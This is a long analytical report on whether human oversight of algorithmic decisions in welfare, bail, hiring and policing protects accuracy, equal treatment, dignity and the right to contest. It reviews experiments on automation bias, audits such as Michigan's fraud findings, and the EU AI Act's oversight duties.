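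*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. The forcing functions required some participants to decide before seeing the suggestion, others to click a button to see it, and others to wait 30 seconds for it.

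Participants who used these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They still sometimes followed a wrong suggestion when they would have done better alone. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that lets its staff choose the design may get the least protective one. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a claimant's protection could depend on which caseworker handles the case.

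Agudo and colleagues chose a task closer to a court's work than that experiment's food task. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements that pointed to either guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and half afterwards.

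In the third case, 49 of the 74 people who decided before seeing the AI's assessment (66.2%) were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The assessment was wrong, and after the first group saw it and could change their answers, only 32 of them (43.2%) were right, so at least 17 had abandoned a correct judgment. At the same step, 34.2% of the other group were right, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

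Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong answer. Most of the others who answered incorrectly chose a "medium" probability of guilt, even though the witnesses all pointed to innocence. This suggests that the advice made them unsure without convincing them, but that doubt could still harm a defendant.

A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, confirmed that wrong advice can affect judgment. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had not seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had. This comparison shows the effect of the advice, but not whether making a decision before seeing the advice protects a defendant.

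An experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial risk assessment, cited by Agudo and colleagues, is more encouraging. The most accurate participants were those who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. But the algorithm's advice was correct in some cases and incorrect in others, and people may benefit from correct advice while still giving in to incorrect advice. An agency that recorded officials' decisions before and after they saw the software's advice would at least learn how often it changed their minds, and in whose cases.

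None of these results shows whether deciding first makes decisions more equal. Deciding first might help people who are fair until a biased AI advises them, like the participants in the experiment by Wilson's team. But an official who starts with a prejudiced decision may welcome advice that agrees with it.

### Can training or warnings help?

Knowing about automation bias does not seem to be enough to avoid it. In a 2010 review of automation research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, which affects experts as well as novices. Buçinca and colleagues similarly report that in medicine, forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors beforehand. This research mostly concerns performance, and much of it predates current AI systems.

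Training could also teach overseers which signs of failure to look for and help them keep up their own expertise, as Gaube and colleagues recommend. A caseworker who stops deciding cases herself may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to judge the software. Both proposals are sensible, but the framework does not test them.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not isolate the effect of its warning about discrimination, because everyone who used the discriminatory algorithm received the warning. Without the warning, they might have followed the algorithm more. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same discriminatory algorithm and warn only one of them.

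Wilson's team found a more promising result. Before screening CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link ideas such as race and social status. These participants were more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. Unlike most studies of training, this one measured a form of equal treatment. But it measured choices made soon after the test, and recruiters might forget what they learned from it after a few weeks of ordinary work.

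### What should an organisation change?

In their 2024 paper, Sterz and colleagues argued that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise them. For the caseworker reviewing a housing-benefit claim, they would mean:

- causal power: she can stop the agency from cutting off the payment;
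- epistemic access: she knows enough about the claim and the software to recognise a mistake and correct it;
- self-control: she is in charge of her own actions, and not exhausted, for example;
- fitting intentions: she is motivated to do the job properly.

The conditions help identify what an office lacks. The Dutch tax officials, for example, lacked epistemic access. But the conditions come from a philosophical argument, not a trial, and are hard to test. When bail judges with authority and plenty of information did worse than their algorithm, someone could say they lacked epistemic access because they misread the information. If we can know that only from their results, the conditions do not help us predict who will be effective.

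Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework adds practical questions about time, authority and who is responsible for what. It also distinguishes reviewing a single output from monitoring a system over many cases, which makes problems such as group disparities easier to see. The researchers applied a planning template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helped them find gaps in the plans, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

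Hurried review is common in live systems, and an obvious remedy is to give reviewers more time per case. Faas and colleagues gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, which could save time but would miss mistakes in cases that seem clear-cut. Results from the Colorado trial suggest that longer discussions may help, but the trial did not test this.

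An overseer also needs the authority to refuse an output, though the bail judges show that this authority does not make her refusals correct. Asking her to write down her reasons might improve her thinking and would give a claimant something to challenge. But if she must give reasons only when she refuses, accepting becomes the easier choice, as seems to happen with the UK Home Office's tool. To avoid this, an agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases in which she accepts the output.

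The effect of a second reviewer depends on the rule for combining the two opinions. In the earlier example, Leila catches 75% of wrong outputs but also rejects 10% of correct ones. Suppose an equally accurate colleague joins her and their mistakes are independent. The software makes 80 errors in 1,000 decisions.

| Who can override | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
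| Nobody | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Leila alone | 20 | 92 | 112 |
| Either reviewer | 5 | 175 | 180 |
| Both, if they agree | 35 | 9 | 44 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree gives the fewest errors overall. But if the software's errors are wrongful refusals, 35 people still lose their benefit under that rule, compared with five if either reviewer can intervene. The AI Act's rule for biometric identification resembles the "either" rule, because one reviewer's doubt is enough to block a match. This protects people from wrongful stops but also blocks some correct matches.

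In practice, two reviewers are rarely independent, since they may see the same score, share the same assumptions and rely on each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility.

Feedback could help overseers learn, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for it. But a judge gets feedback only on the defendants she releases, and this feedback could make her harsher, as arrests for violent crime made judges harsher in the mid-Atlantic city. A welfare agency could give more balanced feedback by investigating a random sample of both payments and refusals.

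Audits need to sample the outputs that caseworkers accepted as well as those they overrode. An agency that examines only overrides will find the correct outputs that caseworkers rejected, but not the errors they accepted. It should also compare results between groups. An audit helps people who received wrong decisions only if the agency then reopens their cases.

### Which remedies have evidence for rights?

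Two of these remedies, highlighting gendered words and taking an implicit association test before screening CVs, changed a measure of equal treatment in experiments. Neither experiment involved officials deciding real cases. Highlighting gendered words reduced women's disadvantage partly by increasing errors about men, and an explanation that highlighted different words made the disparity worse. An agency should therefore not assume that explanations will make its decisions fairer.

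Some experiments support having reviewers decide before they see the system's output, but only as a way to improve accuracy. The case for more time, written reasons, second reviewers, feedback and audits rests mainly on plausibility. Audits also let an agency find out whether its other remedies are working, by checking a random sample of its decisions.

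## Does human involvement protect dignity, individual treatment and the right to contest?

Some people would keep a human reviewer even if she never corrected an error, because they believe everyone deserves to have their own case considered and to deal with someone who can understand and answer them. Researchers have mostly measured whether a process seems fair, not whether it gives people either of these things. In two recent experiments, adding a judge who barely reviewed an algorithm's recommendation closed most or all of the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and human judges.

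### The argument from individual justice

An algorithm treats two people alike if it has the same data about them. Suppose two housing-benefit claimants have the same income, rent and payment history, and neither has sent in a tenancy agreement. One forgot, and the other's landlord refuses to provide it. If the software has no field for why the agreement is missing, it gives both claimants the same score.

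Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully achieve "individual justice", which means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), explains why a better model would not be enough. A university could program its admissions software to credit applicants who took an exam in their second language, but somebody has to think of that in advance, and applicants with the same recorded features will still get the same result. A human reviewer can look for information the software lacks and consider circumstances nobody anticipated.

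Binns also warns that some people may get this kind of attention while others do not. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, shows how this can happen in German bank lending. The software it describes approves applications rated green, rejects red ones and sends yellow ones to a risk analyst. One adviser remembered a couple on parental leave he would never have expected to get a mortgage. They got individual attention because he happened to mention them to a colleague, who found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually.

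Front-desk staff generally cannot change a clear result. This saves time, but it means that the software's result determines who gets individual attention. An applicant whose circumstances don't fit the software's categories may get a red light for that reason, and then no analyst looks at her case. Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than AI, but a machine-learning model with the same three colours would create the same problem.

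### The argument from dignity

The argument from dignity concerns how an institution treats people, whatever it decides about them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) trace it to two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller thought courts differ from other ways of settling disputes in letting the people affected present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures show respect by treating people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

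On this account, a benefit claimant deserves the right amount of money and also a person who follows her argument and tells her why it succeeds or fails. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, similarly argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act only partly supports the hope that overseers will bring empathy and attention to context.

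Fuller's version of the argument was easier to defend when software could only produce a score. A language model can now write a relevant reply to a claimant's letter, so anyone who still insists on a human has to explain what that reply lacks. They might argue that nobody has understood the claimant or taken responsibility for the answer.

### Huq's objection

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) begins with a case that seems to count against his position. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her by mistake, and no one discovered this until one conscientious person looked into the result.

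Huq thinks that cases like Taylor's are misleading because they draw attention to the errors that reviewers correct and away from the ones they introduce. His main example is American federal sentencing, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq concluded that human review generally seems to increase errors. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city fit that pattern, but the judge in Dane County, whose results appeared after he wrote, made fewer errors than her algorithm would have on some outcomes.

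He also points out that an unusual fact helps only if the law lets the decision-maker consider it. If a benefit depends solely on income and rent, a sympathetic story cannot change the result. This limits Binns's argument to decisions that leave room for discretion. But even under a strict rule, a claimant may need someone to notice that the agency has recorded her income wrongly.

Huq accepts that people sometimes have information that would correct a mistake, but he would rather improve the data and audit the whole system than review individual cases. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. For him, the important question about Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong. He compares this to criminal trials, where we accept that some convictions will be mistaken. But criminal courts also let convicted people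 appeal, so accepting some errors is no reason to refuse to correct them. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for both an individual right to contest decisions and regulation of the whole system.

Huq objects that defenders of the argument from dignity assume, without evidence, that people feel more respected by a human than by a machine. A hurried official may humiliate claimants or take a dislike to them. Some claimants might prefer to send their bank statements to software because it cannot look down on them.

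### What can evidence settle?

Researchers can study whether people get an answer without settling the moral question of whether they deserve one. A reviewer who never reads the file gives the claimant neither individual attention nor an answer. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim gave patients neither, even if every refusal was correct. Researchers could check whether a reviewer read what the claimant sent, considered anything the software had left out, and gave reasons that responded to the claimant's argument.

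A plan in Nevada shows why a hearing and a signature are not enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that reads hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify an unemployment claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs it if she agrees. Otherwise she revises it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

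People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read at perhaps 250, so a referee could read about eight minutes of testimony in five minutes. Unless she was at the hearing, she would often have to sign without knowing most of what the claimant said. The agency's investigations would also give the referee a reason to agree with the tool. The claimant would still receive a decision with reasons and a person's signature, and could easily believe that the person had weighed the claimant's argument.

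### Does a human make a decision seem fairer?

In their 2022 article, Chen and colleagues reported two experiments with a large sample of Americans. In the first, participants read about a man called John Smith, who always lost. Depending on the story, he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, had to stay in jail while awaiting trial on a drug charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied three things:

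- whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent;
- whether John had a hearing;
- whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result.

Participants considered the human's decisions fairer than the algorithm's. But both were rated fairer when the person affected had a hearing, even though a hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed the person's words. An algorithm that offered a hearing could seem as fair as a human who did not.

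Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of people's preference for the human than beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak or whether the judge understood him. This is a problem for the argument from dignity, which depends on being understood. But participants were judging a stranger's case from a short text, and might care more about being understood if their own freedom were at stake. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

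Neither experiment tested a human reviewing an algorithm. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants evaluated decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The human's review was either thorough or brief, according to a notice of a seminar on the research in the Dutch law journal NJB (*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*).

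Adding a human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the reviewer did very little. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. People rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated joint human-AI decisions about as fair as human ones. The researchers are more hopeful, suggesting that such combinations may preserve trust while saving time. Fairness ratings cannot show which interpretation is right, because that depends on whether the human reviewer actually examines the decision.

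The 2026 experiments are better evidence than Aoki's for Green's claim that oversight can make bad systems acceptable, because they show that people hardly distinguish a thorough review from a token one. But like Aoki's, they did not measure agencies' behaviour.

Feeling respected can be a poor guide to whether a claimant is protected, because she sees so little of the process. She sees the letter, the signature and perhaps a friendly official, but not how long anyone spent on her file. An agency can therefore make her feel respected without changing how it decides. Conversely, a caseworker who questions every deposit in her bank account may save her benefit by finding a mistake, yet leave her feeling like a suspect.

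Perceptions still matter. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more willing to obey the law when its procedures seem fair, although Huq notes that others have challenged this evidence. Public opinion can also help create new rights. Shany (2023) looks at how people have justified new human rights in the past and lists broad political support among the criteria, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. A survey can help show that the public wants a right to a human decision, but it can't show that the right would protect anyone.

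### Who gets a second look?

A right to contest lets people ask for a human to reconsider a decision, and the GDPR grants it for some solely automated decisions. If the first reviewer approved the decision without reading the file, an appeal may be the first time anyone reads it. The claimant also needs to know what to challenge. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, therefore base rights to an explanation of judicial AI on the values that contesting a decision serves.

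A high success rate on appeal shows that appeals help the people who make them, but it shows little about people who don't appeal.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 50 | 500 |
| Appeals | 40 | 40 |
| Successful appeals | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Wrongful refusals never corrected | 18 | 468 |

Both agencies could truthfully report that four in five appeals succeed. To tell them apart, someone would have to check the refusals that nobody appealed.

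Michigan did something close to this when it re-examined its unemployment agency's fraud findings. It left out findings that claimants had already appealed, which were only about 7% of the appealed and re-examined findings combined. The state reversed roughly 44,000, or 70%, of the findings it re-examined. Even if every appeal succeeded, appeals could not have helped most of the people the agency had wrongly accused of fraud.

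Not appealing was therefore weak evidence that someone accepted the finding or deserved it. The lawsuit against the agency alleged that some people never saw its questions, so they may not have known there was anything to contest.

Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to influence who appeals. He also expects some people with weak cases to appeal and win, because a reviewer cannot easily tell them from people with strong ones. He gives reasoning for this but no data. If he is right, appeals can produce unequal results even when the original errors fall equally on rich and poor and the appeal body treats everyone alike. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 100 better-off claimants and 100 poorer ones. If 30 of the better-off claimants and five of the poorer ones appeal, and 80% of appeals succeed in both groups, 76 better-off claimants and 96 poorer ones still go without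 their benefit.

Institutions can also reserve human attention for favoured people, which Levesque (2024) calls "analog privilege". In content moderation, for instance, automated systems deal with most users, while a select few get human review.

One person's appeal can help others if the agency learns from it. Huq, who opposes a general right to individual review, concedes that such review might help diagnose problems with a system. In Michigan, a claimant who showed that averaging had distorted her wages would have exposed a mistake that affected thousands of other people. Those people would have benefited only if the agency had checked their files for the same mistake without waiting for them to appeal.

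## What evidence is missing, and does anyone have to produce it?

Researchers know more about whether human review makes decisions accurate and equal than about whether it protects dignity, accountability or people's ability to contest decisions. The table sorts the studies discussed so far by the value they concern and their method. "Direct" means that researchers compared overseen decisions with those of the algorithm alone on a measure of that value. "Indirect" means evidence about something related, such as how often overseers disagree with the algorithm. A dash means that none of these studies covered the point, though others may have.

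| Value | Randomised field trials | Other studies of real decisions | Experiments with invented or adapted cases | Audits, inquiries and journalism | Override statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions and due process | Direct: Dane County | Direct: bail in the mid-Atlantic city | Direct: hotel reviews, birds | Direct: London face matches | Indirect: Poland, Spain |
| Non-discrimination | Direct: Dane County, Colorado | Direct: Allegheny County, Jobindex | Direct: CV screening | Indirect: UK benefit software | Indirect: Kentucky |
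| Attention to individual circumstances | Indirect: Colorado | Indirect: Allegheny County | – | Indirect: Cigna | Indirect: Poland |
| Dignity | – | – | Indirect: fairness ratings | – | – |
| Ability to contest | – | – | Indirect: ratings of hearings | Indirect: Michigan | – |
| Accountability | – | – | Indirect: guilt about biased advice | Indirect: Detroit arrest | – |

The direct evidence in the top row concerns whether decisions were correct, not whether people received notice or a hearing. The direct evidence from real decisions also has a weakness, because researchers always had to calculate what would have happened without human review. Michigan's software did decide real cases alone, but those cases weren't comparable with the ones the state's investigators handled.

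### What do the existing studies leave open?

Most of the studies don't track what happens to people after the decision. They can count wrongful refusals, but not how many of those claimants fell behind with the rent. The Colorado trial is an exception because it used hospital records to track what happened to children afterwards.

Research also focuses mostly on race and gender. The British analysis of benefit software covered other characteristics, such as age and disability, but not what caseworkers did with the software's flags. Combinations of characteristics are even harder to deal with. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an expert on recruitment software warns that correcting one bias may increase another, especially for groups such as women from a migrant background.

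Small numbers make it difficult to study whether caseworkers treat disabled migrants worse than other people. Suppose 10% of claimants are disabled, 10% are migrants, and the two characteristics are unrelated. Then only about ten in 1,000 claimants are disabled migrants. If the software is wrong 8% of the time, it will make about one mistake in those ten cases, which is far too few for a comparison.

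Effects can also change over the years. An evaluation of Kentucky's first few months with risk scores would have missed how far their effect later faded. Overseers may also lose skill. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, the European Parliament warned that relying on AI could deprive people of chances to gain experience and refine their skills. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the final law's explanatory preamble no longer contains that warning. An agency could test for loss of skill by having staff decide a few cases each year without the software.

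The studies of real decisions mostly concern scores, recommendations and matches, but officials now also use AI to prepare text. One system FRA examined transcribes and summarises conversations between caseworkers and benefit applicants. Interviewees said a transcription tool might be less accurate for someone whose disability affects their voice. A caseworker who receives a suspicious score can look for its cause in the file. But if a summary leaves out a claimant's remark that her landlord refuses to provide a tenancy agreement, the caseworker can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. They would have to remember the conversation or go back to the recording, which would take up the time the summary was meant to save.

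### Why is the evidence scarce?

Agencies and companies hold the data. Eticas had to audit VioGén from outside, and only the researcher employed by Jobindex had access to its records. An institution that tells the public a person checks every case has little reason to invite a study that might find those checks useless.

A researcher also needs a record of what the software recommended, what the overseer saw and what she decided. Allegheny County had kept enough of these records for researchers to recalculate the faulty scores years later. Even a complete record can mislead if staff influence the software's output beforehand, as Polish clerks did.

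The lack of an agreed right answer is a problem in court as well as in research. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that it would be hard to prove that automation bias had affected an overseer, because often nobody can say what an unbiased decision would have been. A single decision is not enough to show bias, so a claimant would need a record of many decisions, most of them about other people.

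The remaining obstacle is ethical. The simplest trial would randomly assign some claimants to have their cases decided by the algorithm alone, which would withhold a safeguard from people who might need it. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would often forbid such a trial.

### Can an agency test review without taking it away?

A staggered rollout avoids much of the problem. Suppose an agency has 12 offices and introduces new software in three of them each quarter, in random order. In the first quarter, caseworkers in three offices see the software's recommendations, while in the other nine it stores a recommendation for every claim without showing it to anyone. Investigators then establish the right answer for a random sample of claims from all 12 offices.

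The agency can now compare all three arrangements, with a person deciding every claim. The stored recommendations show how the algorithm would have done alone, the first three offices show how caseworkers do with its recommendations, and the other nine show how caseworkers do without them. If the software is already in use everywhere, the agency could instead introduce an improvement to the review in stages, such as more time per case.

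With only 12 offices, a few unusually good managers could distort the result. Once all the offices have the software, there are none left to compare with, so the effects after five years remain unknown. The design also works less well for bail, where investigators often cannot establish the right answer.

An agency can use seeded test cases to measure directly how well caseworkers review recommendations. It adds invented files to their normal queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a correct one. It needs both kinds because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. The agency knows the right answers because it wrote the files, and it makes sure that no decision on them takes effect, so no real claimant is at risk.

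Seeded cases can also test for discrimination. The agency could create pairs of files that are identical except for the ethnicity suggested by the name, and check whether caseworkers catch wrongful refusals equally often in both groups. If caseworkers catch about half the errors, 100 files per group would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference between the groups, and 400 per group would still leave about seven. An office that handles 1,000 claims a week and limits fake files to 2% of the total would need 40 weeks to get through those 800.

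Test files with planted errors should be added gradually, because a queue full of them would make staff unusually alert. The agency should probably tell staff that test files exist, but not which ones they are. Staff cannot phone an invented claimant, however, so test files would not cover the errors that a good caseworker finds by talking to people.

### What will the AI Act reveal?

The AI Act's high-risk duties, which start to apply in December 2027, will create some of the missing records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Logs from remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified a match, but Article 12 does not expressly require a benefit system to record whether the caseworker accepted its output. An agency could therefore comply and still be unable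 to calculate how often its caseworkers override the system.

Providers must also monitor how their systems perform after selling them. This could expose a fault like the one in Allegheny County's database, but a provider may never learn what caseworkers did with the outputs.

Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public agencies, to assess the risks to fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. That description can be accurate even if the overseers never catch an error. Most providers of systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III will check their own compliance and, as FRA notes, will not necessarily have to publish the full results. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to demand the documentation and sometimes ask for technical tests, but testing the software alone would not show whether human review affects decisions.

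Some systems may be exempt from these duties. A provider can decide that its product is not high-risk if the product performs only "a preparatory task" and does not materially influence decisions. A company that sells software for summarising cases might well claim this exemption. FRA wants regulators to read the exemption narrowly, because selecting or categorising information can also influence a decision.

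### What did the Fundamental Rights Agency find?

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA's researchers carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They asked about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks to rights. It was unclear how effective most of the safeguards they mentioned were, or whether anyone had tested them.

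None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They knew about data protection and, increasingly, discrimination, but much less about other rights. Nobody interviewed about policing mentioned the presumption of innocence. Overseers are unlikely to protect rights that the people who designed their jobs have not considered.

Some of the safeguards they listed would do little for the person affected. One was to tell staff clearly that they have final responsibility, which assigns blame in advance but does not help them find mistakes. Another was to make a system produce more false positives, and tell staff about it, so that they don't trust it too much. That might make caseworkers more sceptical, but in a fraud system each false positive puts a person under suspicion.

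The 38 interviews show that some organisations rely on human oversight without knowing whether it works, but they are too few to establish how common these practices are. They also took place before much of the guidance on the AI Act existed. FRA recommends both public investment in testing and independent bodies with enough money and expertise to check companies' assessments.

### What did British MPs and peers ask for?

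The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), calling for an AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The regulator could test systems, order companies to withdraw them, and provide remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs for those affected.

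The committee also wants ministers to use their existing powers under the UK GDPR to make clear that having a human in the loop does not in itself amount to meaningful involvement. As *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises the argument, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs the authority and time to act on that view.

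These standards are better than requiring only a signature, but they describe the reviewer's position rather than her results, and the two can differ widely, as they did for the mid-Atlantic bail judges. If the regulator examined the software and its reviewers together, the committee's approval process could also apply the EDPS's more demanding test of whether oversight improves decisions.

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government has since replied that it will keep the current framework under review, without committing to an AI Bill or a statutory oversight body.

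Some recent American laws require less. In 2025 Virginia barred AI from making critical criminal-justice decisions without "human involvement". Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* counts this requirement among the most minimal forms of human oversight.

### Should an agency have to prove it first?

The best argument for making agencies produce the evidence is that only they can, because they have the records, choose the software and set the caseload. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposes a "reverse burden of proof" to help victims of algorithmic discrimination get redress. This would make it easier to win a case, but only for people who know that an algorithm affected them and have the means to complain. A duty to test before deployment would also protect everyone else.

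The counterargument is that delay also harms people. If the Colorado results are right, the tool would have helped prevent harm to children in families whose scores stayed hidden. Most of the bail judges might have jailed fewer people needlessly if they had followed their algorithm more closely. Officials who decide without software have never had to pass a trial, and many make serious mistakes.

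An invented example illustrates the dispute. Caseworkers at an agency wrongly refuse 800 claimants a year. With new software and human review, that number would be either 500 or 1,100, but nobody knows which yet. The agency expects to use the software for five years, and a reliable test would take one year.

| Policy | Wrongful refusals over five years if the system is better | If it is worse |
|---|---|---|
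| Use it at once and never check | 1,500 fewer | 1,500 more |
| Test for a year, then decide | 1,200 fewer | No change |
| Use it at once, check, and withdraw it after a year if it is worse | 1,500 fewer | 300 more |

Testing a system before using it is better than using it and never checking, unless the agency is more than 83% sure that the system is better. But if the agency would actually check and withdraw a bad system, using it at once is better whenever success is more likely than failure. The case for requiring proof before deployment therefore depends heavily on whether institutions notice and correct their mistakes. Michigan's software decided fraud cases alone for almost two years, and Robodebt lasted about four. Software can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, as wage averaging did, while individual officials' mistakes tend to vary.

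A staggered rollout is a compromise that lets some claimants benefit early while limiting how many people a bad system harms. It also answers the practical objection that an agency cannot provide proof beforehand because it cannot study real use until the system is in use.

Supporters of early deployment can win this argument without showing that human review works, because the table compares the new system with caseworkers deciding alone. A system could reduce wrongful refusals even if its reviewers approved every decision it made. But an agency that cites those reviewers as its safeguard against discrimination needs separate evidence that their review protects against it.

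A small town that could never process 800 test files can fairly object to the cost. A regulator could run one test for many towns that use the same software, although the result would apply only to offices with similar staff and workloads. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, report the technology sector's worry that regulation could stifle innovation, because companies keep updating AI systems after release. Updates also limit how long any proof stays valid, because caseworkers who have learned to spot one version's mistakes may miss the next version's. An agency would therefore need to rerun its seeded cases after each major update.
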